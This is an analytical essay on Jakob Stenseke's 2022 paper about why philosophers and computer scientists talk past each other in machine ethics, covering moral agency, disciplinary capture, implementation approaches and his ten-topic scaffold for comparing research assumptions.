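# Jakob Stenseke's "Interdisciplinary Confusion and Resolution in the Context of Moral Machines" (2022)

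## What disagreement about moral machines does the paper address?

Researchers in machine ethics try to give artificial systems some capacity for ethical decision-making, and ask whether anyone can or should do this. Moral philosophers and computer scientists do most of this work, and they often talk past each other. In *Interdisciplinary Confusion and Resolution in the Context of Moral Machines*, Stenseke (2022) tries to explain why and proposes ways to reduce the confusion.

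Jakob Stenseke wrote the paper while he was a doctoral student in practical philosophy at Lund University in Sweden. *Science and Engineering Ethics* published it on 19 May 2022. The 17-page paper later became the first of seven in his doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025).

Stenseke concludes that researchers will need to integrate their disciplinary perspectives further to meet the large challenges that AI poses. He argues that in machine ethics they can do this through collaboration between moral philosophy, which supplies the "oughts", and computer science, which supplies the "cans". He expects this collaboration to go better if researchers avoid disciplinary capture (one discipline's standards, values and methods taking precedence in joint work) and spell out the views underlying their disagreements.

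### Machines that face moral choices

Suppose a care robot reminds an elderly woman to take her heart medicine, and she refuses. The robot could remind her again later, phone her daughter, or do nothing. Whether a programmer chooses in advance or the robot follows a procedure for choosing on the spot, the choice affects her health, her privacy and her right to run her own life. A machine that makes or acts on such moral decisions is an artificial moral agent.

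Machine ethics is a different subject from the ethics of the people who make and use robots. The roboticist Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, defines robot ethics as ethics for humans and machine ethics as ethics for robots. Whether a company may sell a care robot that records everything in the flat is a question for robot ethics, while what the robot should do about the refused pill is one for machine ethics.

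Researchers disagree about what a machine needs to count as an artificial moral agent. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), the main survey of systems that people have designed or built, avoids the term and uses "ethical machine" instead, because too much depends on what counts as an agent. It does describe the philosopher James Moor's well-known four levels. An assembly-line robot that puts someone out of work has an ethical impact, though nothing in it concerns ethics. An autopilot is implicitly ethical, since its designers built safety into it. An explicit ethical agent uses ethical knowledge or reasoning when it decides. A full ethical agent can also justify its judgements, and so far only humans qualify, partly because they have consciousness and free will. A care robot that weighs the woman's refusal against her health would be an explicit ethical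 agent. Much of the disagreement is over whether that is enough to make it a moral agent in any serious sense.

### Ethical theories and ways to program them

Stenseke divides moral philosophy into the usual three branches. In applied ethics, philosophers work out what is right in a particular case, such as whether the robot may phone the daughter against the woman's wishes. In normative ethics, they look for general standards that would settle many such cases. In metaethics, they ask what morality is, including whether moral judgements can be true and how anyone could know that they are.

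Three normative theories come up often. Tolmeijer and colleagues introduce them with the example of a woman on the subway who helps an elderly man being harassed by teenagers. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce, approves because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement. (Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of theories based on outcomes.) A deontologist, who judges acts by rules and duties, approves because people have a duty to help those in distress. A virtue ethicist approves because the woman's act shows benevolence and courage.

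All of them approve, but a programmer would have to implement each one very differently. A utilitarian care robot needs a measure of the woman's well-being and a forecast of what happens if she skips the pill. A deontological one needs rules, and a rule about respecting her refusal will eventually conflict with a rule about protecting her health, so somebody has to rank them. A virtuous robot is even harder to specify, because it is unclear whether a machine has a character and, as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out, nobody can tell from a series of good actions whether an agent is virtuous without knowing the reasons behind them.

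Designers must also choose how to put ethics into the machine. In *Artificial Morality* (2005), Allen, Smit and Wallach proposed the scheme that most later writers have used. In a top-down design, programmers translate moral knowledge into instructions, and the system reasons from them in each case. Its behaviour is predictable, but human moral knowledge is rarely tidy enough to translate without loss. In a bottom-up design, the system learns how to act from examples or feedback. Programmers don't have to write out the principles, but the system may learn the wrong ones or act badly in unfamiliar situations. A hybrid design combines the two. For example, the care robot might have a fixed ban on handing out a double dose but learn from experience how often to remind. The scheme has remained in use since the rise of machine learning. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*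 (2023), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi treat it as a continuum and find that popular techniques sit at the extremes, using either hard-coded rules or only learning.

### What machines ought to do and what people can build

Stenseke says that moral philosophers want to know what humans ought to do, while computer scientists want to know what computer systems can do. He applies this contrast to machine ethics, where the philosophical approach is the conceptual study of what computer systems ought to do, and therefore which systems people ought to build. The engineering approach is the study of what kind of morality engineers can implement in a computer system, and therefore which moral systems they can build.

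In the care robot example, someone following the engineering approach might encode a few duties, run the robot through simulated refusals and report how often it acted acceptably. Someone following the philosophical approach might ask whether a machine should overrule a patient at all, or whether "acceptably" meant anything more than "in the way the designers preferred".

Stenseke thinks a major source of the disagreement about moral machines is that philosophers need not confine themselves to what is technically possible, nor engineers to what philosophers would find justified. At their worst, he thinks, philosophers speculate about the moral consequences of machines that nobody can build, and computer scientists turn a complex moral matter into an optimisation problem and then "solve" a simplified version of it. As a result, forecasts in the literature range from machines that are morally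 better than people to machines that end humanity. Some are based on current technology and others on what might be possible in the very long run, and readers cannot always tell which.

Stenseke qualifies the division in two ways. First, plenty of work mixes the approaches, including his own 2021 proposal for building virtuous machines with the help of machine learning. Second, philosophical work can be normative or speculative. Normative work criticises or advocates a particular kind of machine morality, and some of it only critiques what engineers have made. Speculative work explores a possible moral machine without necessarily concluding whether anyone should build it.

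If the philosophical approach is about what systems ought to do, it is odd to include speculative work that draws no conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Philosophers have also written a great deal about a "can" question, whether a machine can be a moral agent. So "ought" and "can" do not neatly separate philosophers from engineers. The distinction is more useful as a rough guide to what each discipline rewards than as a way of classifying papers.

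### The quarrel over moral agency

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and, on many accounts, be held responsible for what it does. Stenseke draws on the philosophers Behdadi and Munthe (2020) to diagnose the debate about whether machines can be moral agents. Their review, *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, called the debate "conceptually confused and practically inert".

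They found most of it stuck between two conceptions of moral agency. On what they call the standard view, a moral agent must have the inner capacities of rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be that agent. Their main example is the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who argued in 2006 that an agent must have an internal state, made up of beliefs, desires and other such attitudes, that gives it a reason to act and directly causes what its body does. On Johnson's account, a machine that makes the same movements as a person without these mental states is only behaving, not acting.

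On the functionalist view, the thing only needs to behave and respond in the right ways. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended this view in 2004 and spoke of a "mind-less morality". They required only that an agent interact with its surroundings, be able to change its state without an immediate outside prompt, and be able to adjust how it does so based on past interactions. The care robot could plausibly meet all three conditions if it revises its reminder schedule after seeing how the woman responds, but it would fail Johnson's test.

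Behdadi and Munthe doubt that the standard and functionalist views of moral agency conflict as directly as they seem to. Their best reason is an argument they take from Linda Johansson. Even if moral agency requires mental states, as the standard view holds, nobody observes another person's mental states directly. People infer them from behaviour, so a machine that showed the same signs should be treated as if it had the states too. Anyone who accepts this can keep the standard view as a theory and apply the functionalist one in practice, which leaves very little of the original dispute. The argument doesn't end the disagreement, because someone who thinks a machine's inner life matters however it behaves will reject it.

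The charge of confusion also rests on Behdadi and Munthe's finding that writers use different concepts of moral agency under the same name, often without explaining them. Some hold that a machine could be a moral agent without being responsible for what it does, while others assume that agency requires responsibility. Still others have coined new terms, such as "quasi-responsibility" and "surrogate agency", which makes it even harder to tell who disagrees with whom. Behdadi and Munthe also call the debate "practically inert" because it doesn't help anyone decide what to do with actual machines. For example, a dispute about the necessary and sufficient conditions of agency doesn't help a hospital decide who is responsible for a robot's mistake.

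They propose that philosophers stop asking whether machines meet the conditions for moral agency and ask instead how far machines should take part in human practices that normally presuppose it, such as distributing responsibility. They add that people can discuss this without using the term "moral agent". Stenseke adopts their diagnosis but wants researchers to keep the contested concepts and state what they mean by them. He offers a list of ten topics for this purpose, beginning with consciousness, autonomy and rationality.

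Behdadi and Munthe's diagnosis also supports Stenseke less than it might seem to. They set out to redirect a philosophical debate, and most of the confusion they document is among people arguing about philosophy of mind and action. This is good evidence that the concepts are confused, but weaker evidence that a gap between philosophy and computer science causes the confusion, since it also seems to arise among philosophers.

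### What Stenseke adds to earlier surveys

Stenseke credits earlier surveys with clarifying and classifying the technical approaches to moral machines. Tolmeijer and colleagues, for example, sorted 49 papers describing 48 machines by the ethical theory behind each machine, how its designers implemented that theory, and the technology they used. But the field still lacked, he writes, an account of the foundations beneath its many perspectives and of the conflicts they can cause. He wants to identify the assumptions that researchers bring from their training and seldom state, about what counts as a result, what research is for, and what a word like "autonomy" means.

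Stenseke overstates his novelty when he says that "no work" had done this. Tolmeijer and colleagues, a team of ethicists and computer scientists, had already warned that philosophers working alone may produce theories too abstract to implement, and that computer scientists working alone may implement a faulty reading of a theory. Earlier still, in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit predicted that different specialists would build a moral machine differently. Engineers might treat ethics as one more set of constraints for a program to satisfy. Philosophers would probably want to encode a theory, although some would think the computational project misguided, and psychologists would look to how children acquire a moral sense. Behdadi and Munthe had examined the hidden assumptions in the debate on agency. None of these works both set the aims, methods and justifications of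 philosophy and computer science side by side and gave researchers a tool for comparing them, so Stenseke's claim looks fair if it is limited to that.

Stenseke does not think such a comparison can resolve all the conflicts, or even that it should. He thinks some disagreement may be necessary, because a field with many methods and values can take in more than a unified one could. Early in the paper he believes that clarification can disentangle "a significant amount" of the conflict, but by the conclusion he has reduced this to "at least some disputes and misunderstandings". The smaller claim is easier to defend. Two researchers who differ over whether the care robot is a moral agent may well find that they meant different things by the words, but they could define every term they use and still disagree about whether it should phone the daughter.

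## How can one discipline come to dominate joint work on moral machines?

Stenseke's first remedy is for philosophers and engineers to work together and accept limits from each other. He wants technical feasibility to inform what morality a machine ought to have, and moral considerations to guide which of the feasible machines people build. He notes that Johanna Seibt and colleagues proposed much the same for social robots in 2018. They complained that roboticists first investigate what robots can do and ethicists only afterwards discuss what robots should do, and wanted researchers to ask both questions from the start.

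In the care robot example, a philosopher might hold that the robot may phone the daughter only if the woman is confused, and never if she has thought her refusal through. A robot that can't tell the difference can't apply this principle, so the philosopher has to ask what such a robot should do. An engineer who can make the robot phone the daughter still needs a reason to make it call.

Philosophers can justify a machine by explaining what good it would do, or criticize it by arguing that nobody should build it. Engineers can build the machine, prove that its program meets a specification, measure how reliably it behaves, and simulate situations it has not yet encountered. In practice they do less of this evaluation than one would hope. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that over half of the papers they surveyed had only an informal evaluation or none, with the rest split about evenly between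 tests and formal proofs. They also found no benchmarks and no consensus on what the correct output would be. These gaps are partly philosophical, because a proof that the robot never phones against the woman's wishes is useful only if the robot should never do that.

Letting "can" inform "ought" could mislead a team. If no robot can tell confusion from considered refusal, the team might conclude that robots needn't distinguish the two, when the better conclusion could be that robots shouldn't handle refusals at all. Stenseke's formula allows either conclusion, and the team's choice may depend on who is running the project.

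### A dispute over parks in central Africa

Stenseke takes the idea of disciplinary capture from the philosopher Evelyn Brister's *Disciplinary Capture and Epistemological Obstacles to Interdisciplinary Research* (2016). Her case study is a bitter dispute between conservation biologists and anthropologists over protected areas in central Africa. Bwindi Impenetrable Forest in Uganda, for example, became a national park in 1991 to protect its mountain gorillas. Local people who had hunted, gathered and kept bees there lost access to the forest, and at least 1,700 reportedly lost their villages without compensation for the land.

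Both groups of scientists said they wanted to collaborate on such problems, but they mostly attacked each other's work. Brister sorts their disagreements into four kinds (facts, standards of evidence, causes and research goals) and argues that each kind reinforces the others. For example, the two groups defined "displacement" differently. Anthropologists used the United Nations and World Bank definition, which includes people who lose their livelihoods. Supporters of the parks usually counted only people who had to move, and sometimes only those who had to move against their will and without compensation. So some anthropologists reported that thousands had been displaced, while a group of conservation biologists wrote that the parks created over the past decade had not physically removed anyone.

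The argument about numbers was also about method. The biologists distrusted the anthropologists' case studies and called for long-term controlled trials. Someone on the anthropologists' side replied that such trials would expose communities to harm just to see how they coped. This disagreement reflected different goals, since the biologists valued the survival of species and the anthropologists valued the right of communities to run their own lives.

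Suppose the two groups had formed a team and adopted the narrow definition on the first day because it was easier to apply. They would then have counted relocated households, for which a quantitative survey works well. An anthropologist who wanted to spend a year learning what the loss of the forest meant to people would have had little to add. Each later decision would have looked sensible given the earlier ones. This is why Brister insists that capture requires no bad faith and can happen even in a team that consults everyone, if criticism from the other discipline doesn't change anything.

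Brister's case shows the conditions for capture more clearly than capture itself, because the biologists and anthropologists rarely got as far as a joint project. Her closest evidence of capture is a 2006 study in which both groups thought that biological research dominated conservation work. Social scientists also complained that biologists invited them in only late or after a management strategy had failed.

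### When engineers dominate

Stenseke thinks the capture of machine ethics by engineers begins with computational simplification, in which a team reduces a complex moral matter to what it can formalise, quantify and compute. His typical example is the "rational agent" of economics, game theory and AI, which picks whichever action maximises a given utility.

To turn the care robot into a rational agent, the team has to put numbers on outcomes. Taking the pill might be worth 10 points, and each further reminder might subtract 1 point for annoyance. If another reminder would raise the chance that the woman takes the pill by 20 percentage points, the expected gain is 2 points and the loss is 1, so the robot reminds her. It stops only when the expected gain no longer exceeds the loss. The team has represented her refusal as a lower chance of success and some annoyance, and has left out her right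 to refuse. If a philosopher on the team objects, the easy fix is to add a number for that right, but a large enough health benefit will then outweigh it.

Stenseke describes the rational agent as self-interested. That fits much of economics but is misleading for AI, where designers can choose any utility function. The robot in this example has no interests of its own and serves the woman's interests as the team has scored them. The rational-agent model's main simplification is that it puts everything on one scale, so enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another.

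Designers of published systems do simplify in this way. In their survey *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) describe a utilitarian program that scores an action in extreme dilemmas by how many people die. They note that many designers illustrate their systems with life-or-death cases, partly to avoid ambiguity, while some leave open how anyone would determine utility. Either way, the designers avoid the hardest part of utilitarianism, which is defining well-being and explaining how to compare it between people.

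Simplifying a model becomes capture when the simplification settles something that the philosophers on the team wanted to discuss, and their objections make no difference. Simplification alone isn't capture, since all modellers simplify, usually for good reasons. Brister also mentions economists' models of self-interested agents, but she calls that scientific imperialism, in which one discipline tries to replace another's methods with its own.

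Stenseke suspects that ideas about what counts as a result may matter even more than simplification. Much of computer science consists of defining computational artefacts and experimenting on them, so people expect an engineering-led project to produce a system and show what it can do. If the team concluded that nobody should build the robot, the project would look like a failure. These expectations and simplification also reinforce each other, because researchers simplify a problem in order to compute it, and they compute it because their discipline rewards that.

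Stenseke thinks engineering-led research, especially on self-driving vehicles and care robots, is more open to market pressure because companies can sell a working system. This is plausible, but his supporting figure is weak. He cites a report that private investment in AI was ten times as large as public offerings in 2020. Public offerings are sales of shares, so the figure compares two kinds of commercial money and doesn't measure how much industry influences research on moral machines.

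The ethicist on such a project may end up writing a few pages about the robot's possible consequences, while nobody justifies building it. Stenseke calls this "ethics washing". In a footnote, he defines the term as the deliberate use of ethics as a communication strategy, sometimes to cover up bad behaviour. That definition fits poorly with Brister's point that capture needs no bad intent. It would be better to separate ethics washing from capture, because a company that hires an ethicist for show has a different problem from a well-meaning team that hires one after settling the design.

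### When philosophers dominate

Philosophers can also dominate a project. Stenseke's first worry is conceptual obfuscation, where they rely on concepts that engineers cannot define formally or turn into a program. Suppose a philosopher asks for a care robot that respects the woman's autonomy. The engineer proposes that it stop after two refusals, and the philosopher replies that counting refusals isn't respect. When the engineer asks what would count as respect, the philosopher gives an account of self-legislation that no programmer could use. The engineer needs a definition to write the program, even though philosophers can work with rich and disputed terms for centuries.

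Stenseke adds in a footnote that philosophers often care about formal definitions, and that formal logic, from Aristotle to Boole, was fundamental to developing computers. But he complains that many questions, especially moral ones, don't translate into a computational setting.

Stenseke's second worry is moral gatekeeping, in which philosophers deny that a machine can be moral because it lacks some feature they say nobody can compute. If a team accepts such an argument at the outset, its engineers have no work to do. Stenseke cites Robert Sparrow's case against moral machines as an example of such gatekeeping.

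"Gatekeeping" and "obfuscation" are both loaded labels. If morality requires something no machine can have, a philosopher who points this out has answered the question, and calling that gatekeeping is unfair. Stenseke defines obfuscation from the engineers' point of view, as the use of concepts that resist their kind of definition. Someone who rejects a concept only because it resists such definition has let engineering standards take precedence, which is what he means by capture. The labels fit conduct better than arguments. A philosopher who never explains, even roughly, what would count as respecting the woman's autonomy is obstructing the project whether or not the concept is sound.

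Philosophers may also waste the engineers' knowledge. Stenseke imagines a project that is meant to give engineers a critical view of machine morality but never reaches them, because its concepts make sense only to philosophers. Policymakers might still listen, because critical philosophy produces conclusions about what people should do. He fears that, in the worst case, philosophers who ignore the technical facts could bring about unjustified political moratoriums.

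But Stenseke also counts the ability to argue for a moratorium among philosophy's strengths, and cites Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins's call for one on selling robots that supposedly reason ethically. He therefore needs a way to tell good moratoriums from bad ones, which takes more than technical knowledge. A moratorium is unjustified if it rests on a false belief about what robots can do, but one based on the claim that nobody needs such robots could be right even if its supporters know little about programming.

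### Do the machines show signs of capture?

As quantitative evidence, Stenseke reports that 28 of the 50 implementations in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey used deontology, consequentialism or both. He calls it "no coincidence" that these theories are the most common. Moral rules resemble the if-then statements of ordinary programming, and utility resembles the objective functions of mathematical optimisation and the rewards in reinforcement learning, where a system learns how to act from rewards and punishments.

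The figure of 28 appears too low. The classification by Tolmeijer and colleagues has 50 entries, because one of their 49 papers describes two systems. The entries divide as follows.

| Ethical theory | Entries |
|---|---|
| Deontology only | 15 |
| Consequentialism only | 9 |
| Deontology and consequentialism combined | 8 |
| Particularism only | 2 |
| Virtue ethics only | 0 |
| Other combinations | 4 |
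| Left to whoever uses the system | 4 |
| Unclear, or not an ethical theory | 8 |

That makes 32 of 50, or 64% instead of 56%. Of the other 18, only two rely solely on particularism, which denies that general principles can settle every case. Three of the four other combinations include consequentialism, and the fourth combines particularism with virtue ethics. The eight unclear entries include attempts to imitate the human brain.

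Stenseke's explanation fits the deontological systems better than the consequentialist ones. At least 11 of the 15 deontological systems use some form of logical reasoning, as he would expect. Five of the nine consequentialist systems use optimisation, but only one uses reinforcement learning, which relies on rewards. Tolmeijer and colleagues also suggest that designers favour classical AI methods because rules correspond directly to deontology. But they included only systems with an ethical theory programmed into them. This excludes, for example, work that derives morality from data about ordinary people's views, and probably raises the share of deontology and consequentialism.

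Zhong and colleagues give no comparable percentage because they aimed for a representative overview, not a full count. They call the consequentialist approach popular, possibly the most popular. They also report a recent rise in virtue-based systems and list seven, including Stenseke's. Datasets of human judgements are also increasingly used, they report. The largest dataset they describe comes from the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey that collected over 40 million decisions about unavoidable car accidents.

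The virtue-based systems show that designers can use a wider range of theories and still simplify as much as before, so the number of theories is a poor measure of simplification. In one system, a vehicle's "character" is its social role, which determines how much weight each rule gets, so an ambulance with a dying patient may run a red light. In another, virtues are preferences between values. Many virtue ethicists would hardly recognise their theory in either system.

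The categories are also uncertain, so a difference of a few percentage points means little. Tolmeijer and colleagues class the vehicle system as one that leaves the choice of theory open. They class a robot by Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield as consequentialist, while Zhong and colleagues class it as rule-based because it follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

Comparing the machines with what philosophers believe is one way to look for an engineering influence. Stenseke does not do this, but he cites a suitable survey to show how rarely philosophers agree. In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers at 99 leading departments about 30 questions, and published the 931 responses in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014). On normative ethics, 25.9% accepted or leaned towards deontology, 23.6% consequentialism and 18.2% virtue ethics, while 32.3% gave some other answer.

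Deontology and consequentialism thus together account for 49.5% of the philosophers and 56% of the machines by Stenseke's figure, or 64% of the machines by the corrected one. This gap is weak evidence, since there are only 50 machines and the categories are so uncertain. The absence of virtue ethics is stronger evidence. About 27% of the philosophers who chose one of the three theories chose virtue ethics. At that rate, six or seven of the 24 machines built on just one of these theories would have been based on virtue ethics, but none was.

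This suggests that how easily designers can program a theory affects which theories they use. It doesn't show that engineers overruled anyone. The philosophers answered a question about ethics in general, and a virtue ethicist could consistently want a care robot to follow strict rules. The figures also don't show whether each team included a philosopher or what that philosopher wanted.

Stenseke mentions an innocent explanation in a footnote, which is that some philosophical views and AI methods reinforce each other. A consequentialist who thinks moral goods are definable and quantifiable will find it easy to work with an engineer whose methods maximise cumulative reward. If they build a robot together, the result may look just like that of a captured project, even though neither has captured the other.

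### The missing case

The most serious objection to this part of the paper is that Stenseke documents no machine ethics project that one discipline came to dominate. His examples are habits of thought and things that might happen. The best reply is that he set out to identify risks and never claimed to measure them. He writes of what "can" occur, and people may reasonably guard against a danger before it has done harm.

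The reply works for most of what Stenseke says, because the habits he describes are familiar and Brister explains how they could take over a project. It doesn't cover his claim that the popularity of two theories is no coincidence, because that claim is about what has already happened. Without cases, nobody can tell whether capture by engineers or by philosophers is more common. This matters in practice because a funder worried about ethics washing would give the philosophers more power, while one worried about unjustified moratoriums might give them less.

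Some evidence also suggests that the usual problem is isolation. Tolmeijer and colleagues thought they saw separate clusters of researchers who confirm one another's assumptions and communicate little with other researchers. Their examples are all technical, such as people who translate ethical theories into logic and people who use machine learning. One discipline can dominate joint work only if there is a joint project, and researchers who barely talk to others in their own field may seldom start one with philosophers.

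Studying a few real teams would help show who chose the first definitions, what the other side objected to, and whether the design changed as a result.

Stenseke accepts that identifying capture is not enough to prevent it. Brister, who is more pessimistic, thinks that clear communication is necessary but that collaborators must also devise research questions and designs that differ from those they inherited. In a later blog post, Brister (2017) recommended being open to importing and adapting other disciplines' concepts, methods and standards of evidence. For the care robot, the philosopher and the engineer might drop both "does it respect autonomy?" and "how often does she take the pill?", and find out together which responses to a refusal patients would accept on reflection.

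## Can ten questions show philosophers and engineers where they disagree?

A philosopher and an engineer each have to find out what the other takes for granted before they can devise a shared question about the care robot. Stenseke's second remedy is a list of ten topics on which researchers can state and compare their views.

### A tool made from Kuhn's paradigms

The idea goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used the term "disciplinary matrix" in the 1970 edition of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* for the commitments that members of a scientific community share. He named four main kinds: laws written as formulas, beliefs about what the world is like, values such as accuracy and simplicity, and exemplars, which are the solved problems students train on. A physics student who applies Newton's second law to pendulums and inclined planes also learns what a good problem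 looks like, though no textbook explains this.

Boon and Van Baalen (2018), in *Epistemology for interdisciplinary research*, turned the matrix into a practical tool. They argue that experts are so used to their discipline's way of working that they hardly notice how it shapes their results. This makes the results hard for people from other disciplines to use. A scientific model, for example, depends on the instruments its makers had and the simplifications their field allows, so an outsider who takes it as a direct description of the world may misuse it. Boon and Van Baalen want researchers to write down the elements of their own matrix, such as the phenomena they study, the questions they ask and the methods they use. They call such a list a metacognitive scaffold, an aid that helps researchers notice and state how their discipline produces knowledge.

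Kuhn used these ideas to explain why scientists with different paradigms fail to understand each other. Newton's followers and Einstein's, for instance, mean different things by "mass". If the matrix causes such misunderstandings, it seems an odd tool for resolving them. Stenseke answers in a footnote, following Boon and Van Baalen, that the matrix provides part of the solution to the problem it creates. Researchers who have spelled out their commitments can look at both sets of commitments from outside.

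Kuhn would probably have agreed up to a point, since he thought that people in such a breakdown could learn to translate each other's language. In a master's thesis at the University of Twente, van den Brink goes further, arguing that disciplinary perspectives are not incommensurable in the way Kuhn thought paradigms were. But Kuhn also thought that much of what scientists learn from exemplars cannot be put into rules. A written list captures only what people can state, so an engineer might answer every question and still leave out whatever makes a result look finished to other engineers.

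Moral philosophy also fits poorly with Kuhn's idea of a shared matrix. He was describing communities that agree on fundamentals, but the philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey divided fairly evenly between three moral theories and "other". Philosophers share no single answer on many of the ten topics, so the list describes a particular researcher better than a discipline.

### The ten topics

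| Topic | Question |
|---|---|
| Consciousness | What sort of consciousness is necessary or sufficient for morality? |
| Autonomy | What kind of autonomy is necessary or sufficient for moral agency and responsibility? |
| Rationality | What sort of rationality is necessary or sufficient for morality? |
| Normative ethics | What is morally good? |
| Metaethics | What are moral judgements, what do moral terms mean, is moral knowledge possible, what is the nature of ethics, and how do people evaluate morality? |
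| Implementation | How should designers put ethics into machines (top-down, bottom-up or both)? |
| Technology | Which technical methods are most suitable? |
| Research aim | What is the overall aim of the research? |
| Justification | What justifies the research? |
| Technological assessment | How realistic is the artificial moral agent? |

Stenseke gives sample answers to each question and says the list is only a starting point. The last topic would help readers tell realistic forecasts from speculative ones. An author could make the distinction in one line, such as "possible in the long term, not feasible now."

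The first five topics all use philosophers' categories. An engineer unfamiliar with non-cognitivism (roughly, the view that moral statements express attitudes rather than describe facts) will need a philosopher's help to fill in the metaethics row. A philosopher, however, can answer most of the technical rows after a short explanation. The exercise therefore favours philosophy, which is awkward because Stenseke recommends it partly as a protection against disciplinary capture.

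### Three words with rival meanings

Consciousness, autonomy and rationality come first because views on whether machines can be moral depend heavily on them. Philosophers who think moral agency requires phenomenal consciousness doubt that a being could tell right from wrong if nothing had ever felt good or bad to it. Those who reject this requirement tend to start, as Johansson does, from the premise that nobody can observe another mind directly.

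Stenseke asks what sort of consciousness morality needs, but his sample answers are dualism, physicalism, functionalism, computationalism and behaviourism, which are theories of what a mind is. A dualist, who thinks the mind is not physical, and a physicalist, who thinks it is, can both hold that a moral agent must be able to suffer. In the table they would appear to disagree about what morality requires, even though they agree. Theories of mind matter for a separate question, whether a machine could ever be conscious. Computationalists think the mind is a kind of computation, so they have less reason than others to rule this out. The row would work better as two questions, whether moral agency requires felt experience and whether a machine could have it.

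Autonomy is the clearest case of one word with two meanings. In AI development, a system is autonomous if it can do a task without human supervision or control. In the Kantian tradition, a person is autonomous if she acts on rules she gives herself. Stenseke's example is a self-driving car, which gets from A to B without a driver but doesn't set its own goal, follow rules it gives itself or have the choice to refuse.

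Mixing up these meanings can make an argument about responsibility invalid. A hospital might reason that its care robot acts autonomously, that autonomous agents are responsible for what they do, and that the robot is therefore to blame for a missed dose. "Autonomous" means unsupervised in the first premise and self-governing in the second, so the conclusion doesn't follow. When the philosopher on the team says the robot should respect the woman's autonomy, the word has another meaning, her right to run her own life.

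Philosophers don't agree on the meaning of autonomy either. The idea that autonomy requires being able to say no comes from the "principle of alternative possibilities", according to which people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. Stenseke cites a 1969 paper by Harry Frankfurt for this principle, but Frankfurt stated it to argue that it is false. So a philosopher can reject that test of autonomy without thinking like an engineer.

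Rationality has the most meanings of the three. In economics and game theory it usually means maximising one's own interests, and in AI it means goal-directed behaviour. Philosophers have used it to mean responding to reasons, deliberating consciously, understanding what others want, and obeying a law one gives oneself. A care robot that keeps reminding the woman as long as the expected benefits outweigh the drawbacks is rational in the AI sense. A Kantian would call it irrational, or more likely non-rational, because it cannot evaluate whether its goal is worth pursuing.

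The table's "Hobbesian empiricism" is probably a slip for "Humean empiricism", which Stenseke lists in the text with Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. Anyone working from the table alone would look up Thomas Hobbes, who had a different theory. Hume thought reason could find the means to an end but couldn't choose the end, so the corrected entry would still overlap a good deal with "instrumental" rationality, which is on the same list.

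Stenseke also notices that a person's answers may cluster. Someone trying to build an ethical machine has to assume it is possible, and may adopt computationalism because it suits the project, even if it isn't the most compelling theory. Stenseke could have added that philosophers who have spent years criticising moral machines have the opposite incentive. Neither incentive affects whether computationalism is true, but it helps to know that colleagues' answers about the mind may depend on their goals.

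### Reasons for building moral machines

For the justification topic, Stenseke borrows his sample answers from critics of the field. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examined the reasons that machine ethicists had given and rejected all of them. Stenseke lists six:

- Moral machines are inevitable. The critics reply that a machine can work in a morally serious setting without having a moral role. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, only advises the human operator.
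- They would prevent harm. Lawn mowers and lifts can hurt people too, and manufacturers fit them with guards and sensors. This makes them safe, and nobody calls them moral.
- They would increase public trust. It is unclear whether people are to trust the algorithm, its designers or the development process, and in each case what they need is openness or proper standards.
- They would stop people misusing robots. Often nobody can say in advance what counts as misuse. A car that won't start for a driver who has been drinking could trap a woman who is trying to escape a violent partner.
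- They would be morally better than humans. This assumes that somebody knows the correct moral standard, and people who hand their moral decisions to machines may get worse at making them.
- Building them would improve our understanding of morality. Human moral judgement depends on emotion, evolutionary history and irrelevant details of the situation, so programming an ethical theory reveals little about it.

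Van Wynsberghe and Robbins announce six reasons but discuss seven, and Stenseke's list omits the extra one, complexity. The argument is that engineers cannot predict what a complex robot will do in every new situation, so the robot needs some moral competence of its own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such robots can operate. Nobody worries about being unable to predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, because all it does is play Go. Complexity is arguably the strongest of the seven reasons, since a care robot in a private flat will meet situations that its designers never thought of, and restricting it to safe contexts might mean not using it.

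In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Fossa, Neely and other machine ethicists replied to the critics, each taking the six reasons in turn. They did not all hold the reasons under attack, but they agreed that the scientific study of artificial moral agents has considerable value. This is compatible with much of what the critics wanted. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins proposed a moratorium only on sales, which they said would give academics time to study the issues. They also thought it best not to give robots ethical reasoning, so some conflict remains. Still, much of the disagreement comes from confusing the case for studying these agents with the case for selling them. Stenseke's question asks only how researchers justify their research, and it would be more useful if it separated the two.

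### Sparrow's argument and Stenseke's virtuous machines

Stenseke doesn't apply the ten topics to an actual disagreement, so the comparison below is this report's own. It uses two papers from 2021 that provide a good test, one arguing that machines cannot be moral and the other explaining how to build virtuous ones.

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, asks readers to imagine Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors stop treatment, the father's organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live another decade with a reduced quality of life. Adam asks a phone app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps well that night. Sparrow thinks most people will find this shallow, although they see nothing wrong with using an app to calculate mortgage payments or relying on a mechanic to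 diagnose a car fault. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, so nobody else can make Adam's decision for him the way they could do a calculation for him.

Sparrow therefore concludes that machines cannot give moral advice with any authority, because they have not lived a life that would give weight to their words. They also cannot act ethically themselves, because no decision is theirs in the way that this one is Adam's, and they cannot feel remorse if they get it wrong. Sparrow accepts that machines' choices can have better or worse consequences, but he thinks the ethics involved is the work of the people who design and use them.

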